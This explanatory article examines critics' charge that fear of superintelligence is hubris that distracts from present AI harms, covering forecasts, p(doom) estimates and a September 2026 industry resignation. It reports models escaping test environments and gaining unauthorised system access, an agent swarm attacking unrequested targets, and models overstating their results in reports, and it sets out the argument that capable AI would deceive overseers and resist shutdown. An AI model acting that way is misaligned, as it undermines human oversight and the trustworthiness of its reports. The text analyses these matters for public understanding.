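# The criticism that fear of superintelligence is hubris and distracts from real harms

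## What the critics say, and what they are answering

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Some researchers, executives and philosophers think companies may build one within years, and that it could kill everyone or leave humans without control over their future. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They want governments to treat it as a priority.

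Critics see hubris in warnings about superintelligence. They say that people who give these warnings claim knowledge nobody has, and that the warnings flatter the people who build AI. Many add that the warnings draw attention away from the harms people already cause with AI, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes, biased decisions, surveillance, labour exploitation and military use. Specialists argued about this for years before it reached the front pages in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused the industry of gambling with human lives.

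### The argument for worry

Risk advocates differ over details, but most of them rely on five steps.

1. Machines can exceed human ability. The brain is a physical object, and no known law of physics caps intelligence at the human level.
2. Machines may improve themselves quickly. An AI that can do AI research can help to build its successor, which then does the research better. The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement.
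3. High ability does not guarantee good aims. A system can be very good at pursuing something that nobody wanted.
4. Badly aimed systems would resist correction. Almost any goal becomes harder to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system has a reason to deceive its overseers, copy itself or evade safeguards.
5. People could lose control, and extinction is one possible result.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, rejects the conclusion but illustrated the first step sympathetically in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Motorcycles go faster than cheetahs, although evolution had no direct path to a motorcycle. Someone who had only ever seen cheetahs might think that nothing could go faster.

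Risk advocates used to support the step about aims mostly with philosophy, but now they also use observation. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a thread archived by the newsletter The Code that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, but have methods that nudge it towards better behaviour. He wrote that the plan, insofar as one exists, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training (giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) to align their own successors.

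A critic needs to refute only one step of the argument. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) disputes the step about aims, holding that an AI powerful enough to end humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues grant superintelligence for the sake of argument and dispute the last step. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. A machine that killed them would cut off its own supplies unless the whole economy, from mines to data centres, already ran without human labour, and people would have many chances to intervene before that. This reply works better against sudden extinction than against loss of control, since a system could dominate people it still needed.

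Risk advocates' argument does not require certainty that AI will cause a catastrophe. As Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put it, almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

### Six claims in one criticism

"Hubris" and "distraction" are loose words, and people who use them may be asserting any of six things.

- Overconfidence: risk advocates state forecasts and probabilities that the evidence cannot support.
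- Self-regard: the belief appeals to those who hold it because it makes their own work the most important in history.
- Salesmanship: AI companies gain when investors, customers and lawmakers think their products powerful enough to be dangerous.
- Misplaced blame: talk of rogue machines hides the people and firms who build, sell and use them.
- Lost attention: the public, the press and legislators have limited time and money, and extinction takes some of what present harms would otherwise get.
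- Wrong priorities: even if the risk is real, harms that are happening now should come first.

The hubris charge is that people who fear superintelligence are overconfident and self-regarding, while the distraction charge is that their warnings misplace blame and draw attention away from real harms. Any of the six claims can be true while the rest are false. A modest person with nothing to sell can still be badly overconfident. A company can profit from an accurate warning, as a maker of smoke alarms profits from true statements about fires. Showing that headlines about extinction push out headlines about deepfakes would not change the probability of extinction. The claim about priorities is partly a moral judgement, so counting headlines can't settle it.

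"Hubris" can also refer to either building superintelligence or talking about it. Critics who call the building hubristic may accept all five steps of the argument for worry, and many risk advocates do talk this way about the companies. Those who call the talk hubristic usually doubt that the companies can make what they promise. The two accusations are in tension, because only the first implies a serious danger. A critic can still make both by arguing that people who want to build a godlike machine and people who dread one share the same inflated idea of what a computer is.

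### From 1965 to 2023

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good already included the condition that people would have to keep the machine under control.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the idea into a full argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By the time Cegłowski spoke in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, the argument had persuaded Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and some Silicon Valley investors. Cegłowski thought their agreement alone obliged sceptics to answer it, and he attacked both the forecast and the habits of mind of those who believed it.

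The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought the dispute to a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called in an open letter for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Within days the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, with whom she had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the signatories were focusing on imagined future systems and ignoring the exploitation and concentration of power already happening. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement, signed by some of the field's leading experts, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

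The words "global priority" drew much of the backlash. Richards and colleagues conceded that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was not impossible and wanted some research on it to continue, but they objected to making it a global priority. They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year, and compared the risk to asteroid strikes, which the world spends little on preventing because they are improbable and other problems are pressing.

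Some people who now want AI to slow down also thought the 2023 letter was premature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

### September 2026

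By the summer of 2026, people warning about superintelligence could cite real incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

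On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon, who was 27, had done research there and at OpenAI for three years and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from a very large body of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that senior staff sounded calmer in the press than in private.

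Coxon's allegation was narrower than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, in which each company carries on because it expects a rival to do worse. He did not call the work fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and in one post he floated a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

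Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Hubinger had also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement, a caveat that most headlines omitted but The State of AI included.

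Researchers call a figure like Hubinger's a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such figures are hard to compare. Hubinger was speaking of extinction within ten years, while Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Reports also differ on what Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, meant by his 10% to 20%. Axios attached the figure to human extinction, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others did not* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attached it to "AI-driven catastrophe".

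Amodei (2026) responded on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI development, at Anthropic and elsewhere. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators.

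The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. He agreed with Coxon's diagnosis but not fully with his remedy. Coxon was willing to consider a ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he now proposed legislation including speed limits on self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The risk advocate Olle Häggström (2026) was scornful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had already compared the original plan to easing off the accelerator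 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he found the new offer even weaker.

Coxon's warning drew far more attention than earlier ones. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, over much the same complaint, had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Coxon's warning led cable news. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, was preparing a bill to pause AI development. In a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, 64% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The poll is dated 9 September, a day after the posts, so it is unclear how much they affected the result.

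Lichtenberg's explanation for the reach has little to do with the quality of the argument. Voters had turned against data centres in the preceding months, and people find a belief more plausible when they see it repeated everywhere, whether or not it is true. On that account, the size of the audience is not evidence for or against Coxon.

Rebuttals began within two days and addressed different parts of the warning. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticized its imprecision, using a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, R = H × E × V. Benthall accepted that the exposure is enormous, since it includes every human life until the sun burns out. But he argued that the hazard is simply "AI", which is too vague to be assigned a probability, and that far more mundane losses are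 likelier. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objected to the date. Davila Montenegro argued that anyone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 still needs separate arguments that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then eliminate humanity by the same year.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had produced no emails or screenshots, named no project to shut down and suggested no legislation. The last point is a little unfair, because he had suggested a ban. The complaint about evidence is stronger, although the summer's escapes were already public, so he did not need to leak them.

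Many people also suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Coxon answered that he had left two months before any of his equity was due to vest, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. That clears him of one financial motive, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's motives were.

It is harder to judge how much weight to give the agreement of Coxon's colleagues. The technology writer Nathan Hamiel gave it very little. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), he called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and suggested that Coxon was too immersed in the industry's thinking. Reporters at Axios, who had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies, conceded that nobody outside could validate the warnings, but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Insiders do have evidence that outsiders lack, but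 Anthropic deliberately recruits people who take extinction risk seriously, so agreement among ten of its researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers would be.

### Who the critics are

The critics have different concerns, and several would object to being grouped together. AI ethics researchers such as Gebru focus on the people AI systems already hurt, and they want to hold the companies responsible. Gebru's reply to the September warnings was about who gets blamed when people talk of rogue machines. Scholars of technology and society are more interested in how predictions affect an audience. One of them, the historian Lee Vinsel, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a product and so helps to advertise it. Religious thinkers, whose texts now include a papal encyclical, ask about pride and idolatry, and they often object more to the wish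 to build such a machine than to the fear of it.

Sceptical computer scientists dispute the forecast. Some doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence at all, while Richards and three colleagues doubt that superintelligence would lead to extinction. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, works in the industry as a vice president at Google. Journalists tend to ask for proof, or for something the public can act on. Franzen, a journalist and self-described fan of generative AI, rejects the extinction scenario but fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others. He supports international cooperation on AI security.

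Opponents of regulation use much of the same vocabulary for a different purpose. The investor Marc Andreessen has called AI doomers "a cult" and AI regulation the foundation of a new totalitarianism, Fortune (2024) reported. His firm has put billions of dollars into AI companies, so he is open to the same suspicion of self-interest that critics direct at Anthropic. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of self-serving fear-mongering, and 404 Media observed that many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree with him. But Gebru and her colleagues want stricter rules for the systems that companies already sell, while Andreessen wants companies to develop AI without such constraints.

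## Whether forecasts of superintelligence claim more than anyone can know

Some critics who call risk advocates overconfident say that the argument leading from today's AI to catastrophe rests on guesses about what intelligence is and what it can do. Others say nobody could know that the chance of extinction is 10% rather than 1% or 0.01%. The second objection, even if correct, doesn't remove the reason for worry, since a risk that nobody can measure may still be large.

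### Cegłowski's objections to the premises

Cegłowski began his talk, published by Idle Words, with a question someone asked in 1945 about whether the first atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has comparable laws for minds. Cegłowski compared the study of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy, whose practitioners worked hard and asked good questions but lacked the instruments to answer them.

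He found six premises in Bostrom's book: minds exist, they arise from ordinary physics, much better minds than ours are possible, computers can still get far smaller and faster, a machine mind would run at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. He mostly accepted the early ones. Most of his objections were to the claims about self-improvement and motives, and to the unstated assumption that more intelligence brings more control over the world.

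His best-known examples are about whether intelligence brings control. Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a cat carrier, and Einstein might have managed it, but only by force. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks tried to massacre emus and failed. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* included a brilliant professor but still couldn't build a boat, because much of what we call human intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation rather than to any one person.

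The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, answered the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It pointed out that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, hire freelancers, rent computers and copy software, and that people are easier than cats to persuade, pay or blackmail. It added that the cleverer side tends to win over repeated encounters. People once fought rats with clubs, for example, and now use traps, poison and birth control. In reply to the example of the castaways, MIRI argued that copies of a program can share whatever one of them learns, so a rack of servers might hold the equivalent of several villages of Einsteins.

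The animal examples show that intelligence can fail in a single encounter, but they are poor evidence about a contest lasting decades, and humans have driven many species extinct without trying to. The island example is a better objection, because even a very clever machine would need laboratories, factories and time for experiments, and a million copies of it could not make a cell culture grow faster.

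Cegłowski questioned whether an AI could repeatedly improve itself. He noted that no surgeon can operate on the part of their own brain that is good at surgery, get better and repeat, and said artificial minds might be just as tangled. He argued that the AI of 2016 worked because engineers poured huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which left nothing obvious for a machine to tweak. He added that intelligent creatures need long childhoods. MIRI answered that software is different, because a program that finds a faster way to do its own calculations can install the change and restart, or build a modified copy. In reply to the point about childhoods, it noted that AlphaGo was about two years old when it beat the 33-year-old Go champion Lee Sedol.

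Ten years later, Cegłowski's description of how AI improves holds up fairly well, since much of companies' progress still comes from more data and computing power. The conclusion he drew from it has held up less well, because AI systems that nobody can adjust by hand can write code and now do part of the work of building their successors. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment. That was mostly fair in 2016, but researchers can now test whether a model deceives its overseers or breaks out of a test environment, although they still can't experiment on a superintelligence.

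Cegłowski also doubted that a very clever machine would pursue one simple goal, such as making paper clips, at everyone's expense. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motives, and said the smartest person he had ever met spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI replied that a complicated organisation can serve a simple aim, as a corporation does when it maximises its value. It also warned against counting on machines to be lazy, because companies profit from systems that do more.

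The Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers once made a related objection. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, in which his main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everybody. He now counts his arguments from that time among those that occur to people first and already have well-known rejoinders. The rejoinder here is that a system could resist shutdown to protect its task, without anything like a desire to live. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also includes resistance to correction as a step in its reconstruction of the case for worry. Gowers remains very unsure how big the risk is, and asks only that people who dismiss it know the standard replies and have answers to them.

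One of Cegłowski's objections works against him, since most risk advocates would use it to support their own case. He said that people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of giving a self-improving machine reliably good values at the first attempt. MIRI agreed, and took this as a reason to design systems that don't depend on getting everything right the first time.

### Intelligence, power and the missing blueprint

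Cegłowski also objected that the word "intelligence" is too vague to support the argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed that objection into an alternative view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

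Some critics would rather talk about power than intelligence. Intelligence is roughly the ability to solve problems, while power is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge, tools and technology. On this view, an AI could become far better at solving problems without becoming much more powerful, unless people gave it money, access and authority. For example, a president's adviser may be cleverer than the president but unable to launch a missile.

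The distinction between ability and power exposes a gap in many versions of the argument for worry, which go straight from "more capable than people" to "able to overpower people". They leave out the many decisions people make about what a system is permitted to do. But ability can also be a way of getting power. A system that is good at finding flaws in software can gain access that nobody granted, as happened in the incidents of summer 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger where power depends on things that are slow to build and easy to see, like factories, than where it depends on access to computer systems.

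They are also modest about what they know. They describe their forecast as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and don't try to look beyond a world with much more advanced AI because they reject a sudden takeoff. A median forecast leaves room for disasters, so someone could agree with them about the most likely future and still give catastrophe a 10% chance.

Cal Newport, another computer scientist, put the objection more bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, in September 2026: "We have no idea how to create such machines." He thinks many key inventions are missing and that enlarging language models won't supply them. In his view, companies dodge the difficulty by promising that the models will work out the rest themselves.

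Newport is right that nobody has published a design for a superintelligence. The lack of a design would be decisive against a plan to bridge the Atlantic, but it is weaker evidence here, because nobody had a design for the abilities of current models either. Developers choose a network, the data and a training method, then run tests to find out what the model can do. Newport's argument still shifts the burden of proof to people who say that superintelligence is a few years away. They need evidence that present methods lead there, and "the models will figure it out" is itself a prediction that needs support.

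### What kind of number a p(doom) is

When Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, hardly anyone asked where the number came from. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Hubinger was sincere but thinks the figure was "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work".

Many probabilities come from counting. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites John Graunt, who went through London's parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo the sums. Other probabilities come from theory, like the physicists' answer about the atmosphere. AI has never caused an extinction, and there is no accepted theory for calculating how often it would. A p(doom) is therefore a subjective probability, a measure of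 how strongly one person believes something.

Such a number still means something, so Ball goes too far if he thinks every probability needs a formal method. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%, extinction within ten years would surprise him about as much as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Under the rules of probability, he also cannot think extinction by AI more likely than the arrival of an AI able to cause it, and new evidence should change his number by a definite amount.

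In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that his estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 3.38% about a year earlier. His odds therefore rose from about 1:29 to about 1:5. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, that change is justified only if the evidence from that year was about six times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. If he had judged it three times as likely, his estimate would have risen to between 9% and 10%, and at twelve times it would have risen to about 30%. Few people could explain why the right factor was six rather than three or twelve, and the decimal places imply a precision that nobody has.

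Forecasters earn trust by being calibrated. For example, about 10% of a calibrated person's 10% forecasts come true, and about 70% of their 70% forecasts. A single forecast can't show calibration; it takes a large set. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tests forecasters: Tetlock defines an event precisely, sets a deadline and waits. Harford notes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory test when the event is everyone's death. Survival would also teach us little, because someone who gave extinction within ten years a 0.1% chance would have given survival only about 1.1 times the probability that someone who said 10% did.

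Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when a head of alignment science puts the existential risk from AI at 10%, most people assume from the job title that this is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

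The spread of published figures supports his view. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a 99.99% probability of doom from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the other end, Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist and long-standing sceptic, says that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". LeCun gives no figure but still compares two probabilities, which shows how hard it is to avoid forecasting.

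Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask what readers would do if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. They argue that readers would ask for the evidence, and should do the same with AI. That is fair, but governments cannot avoid acting on some view of the risk. A government that refuses to estimate the risk and changes nothing is acting as though it were small.

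People can plan without agreeing on a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends using forecasts to construct scenarios. Defence planners prepare for an attack if it is plausible and would do great damage, even while they argue about its probability. Another approach is the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Smaller disasters happen often enough for researchers to score the forecasts, but neither these systems nor anyone else has a track record on catastrophes that kill about a tenth of humanity. According to Harford, the systems put the chance that AI causes one below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

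### Multiplying the five steps

People can at least check whether their overall figure fits their beliefs about its parts. The argument for worry has five steps. To put numbers on them, each has to become a statement about what will happen by some date: someone builds machines far beyond human ability, those machines improve quickly, their aims are bad, they resist correction, and people lose control. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance of the whole chain is then the product:

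P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% probability should give the whole chain only 33%, because 0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33. At 60% a step, the answer is about 8%. To reach Hubinger's 10%, the steps must average about 63%. Yudkowsky, whose figure the Cosmos Institute puts at 95% or more, needs about 99% on every step, and Yampolskiy needs 99.998%. Few people can justify that much confidence in five successive claims about machines that do not exist.

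The same calculation is awkward for people who dismiss the risk. Even a 0.1% risk isn't trivial, since Gowers notes that cutting the probability of extinction by that much would save over eight million lives in expectation. A critic could get the total below 0.1% by giving each of the five steps 25% or less. But many critics accept most of the argument and reject one step, as Franzen does when he says that a very intelligent machine would value humanity. If he gave the other four steps 80% each, he would have to put the chance of bad aims below a quarter of 1%, which takes much more confidence than finding that step unconvincing.

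Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument for catastrophe can understate the risk. Splitting the argument into more steps makes it look weaker, because people rarely raise the individual probabilities enough to compensate. Ten steps at 80% each give only about 11%. The calculation also covers just one route to disaster, and adding others raises the total. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, describe a route that requires no superintelligence, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

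The third, less obvious trap is to average the probability of each step before multiplying. When the same uncertainty affects all the steps, this makes the total too low. Suppose two pictures of the world seem equally likely. In one, each of five steps has a 90% chance, and in the other each has a 10% chance. The whole chain has a 59% chance in the first picture and almost none in the second, so its overall chance is the average of the two, close to 30%. Averaging first would give each step a 50% chance and the whole chain only 3%.

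Bates takes up the same problem from the sceptical side in *Dissolving AI Risk*. His best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but he thinks a single average hides what matters when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the example with two pictures, a person could similarly say that we are equally likely to be practically safe or in terrible danger. That is more informative than "30%", and it shows researchers what they need to find out.

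### How forecasters have done so far

The five-step calculation only tests whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other. To find out whether those beliefs are accurate, researchers have to compare old forecasts with what happened. Most of the forecasts they can score are about how fast AI becomes more capable. Whether that progress leads to superintelligence and whether superintelligence would be lethal are two separate questions.

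For a long time the record of AI forecasts favoured sceptics. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), collected decades of such predictions and found that many placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like both those of non-experts and older ones that had already failed.

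Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly erred by underestimating AI progress. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. AI improved much faster than they expected. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and experts underestimated it even more.

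The most careful test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, of whom 89 were experts in various fields and 80 were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. They first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group. The organisers then combined teams of experts with teams of superforecasters, who debated again and revised their forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could earn rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

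The debate changed few minds. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Moderate disagreement about each step of the five-step calculation can produce this eightfold gap. Multiplying five probabilities of 50% gives about 3%, and multiplying five of 33% gives about 0.4%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, the two groups had given these probabilities to the results that actually occurred:

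| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who worried less about extinction, did so by much more. This doesn't show that the more worried group has better judgment in general, because the experts did worse on the climate questions. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters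 in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither did better than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage, because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. Still, the result is a reason for people on both sides to be humble about elaborate theories of the future.

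Critics can also point to surveys of researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which is 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Slow adoption alone does not easily explain a 69-year gap between two such similar events. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. These results suggest that many respondents have no settled view. Their dates have nonetheless moved earlier, as have those from prediction markets and from models based on computing power.

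The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Its members later thought it could take longer. Before their latest revision, even the member with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would exist before 2029. Then, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors said that such AI will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

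Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and these forecasters publish their changes. But a predicted date that is only a year or two away and has moved by two years should have wide error bars. A major strength of the forecast is that people will be able to check it fairly soon.

### What sceptics said, and what AI did next

Sceptics have made checkable claims as well. Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, gave one of the most specific accounts in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025). He argued that nobody had seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described the idea, and that no AI had improved itself in a sustained way without human help. He also argued that human researchers had originated every major design advance between 2023 and 2025, and that companies were paying more and more for less and less progress.

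His evidence for diminishing returns looks weaker now. He pointed out that annual gains on the MMLU exam had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. Sarma and colleagues note that models often get close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years.

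METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without a ceiling. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers, so the figure is weaker evidence about jobs where success is hard to judge.

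Newport also made a claim about software that resembled a prediction. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, written before the events of September 2026, he said that the best coding models seemed to struggle to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. Whether or not that was accurate then, it doesn't describe models that finish a day's worth of skilled programming.

AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were translating and completing known mathematics. But in November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis,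 which had been open since 1859. A year earlier El Louadi had called the models of the day "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". Models are still statistically trained, but "narrow" no longer describes them.

His claim about who originates new methods in AI has held up better. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested almost exactly this claim. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised, which the models had never seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

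AI can speed up research, as the AI Futures Project and Amodei both report, without yet being able to run it. El Louadi can therefore still say that nobody has observed recursive self-improvement without human involvement. But Good's argument applies only once machines can do the research themselves. If he is right, we should expect what El Louadi describes until then, steady progress that humans fund and direct, so sixty years without an intelligence explosion are only weak evidence against him. This gives risk advocates little support, though, because anyone can explain the lack of an explosion by saying that machines haven't reached the threshold yet, unless they name the threshold and a date in advance.

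### From ability to danger

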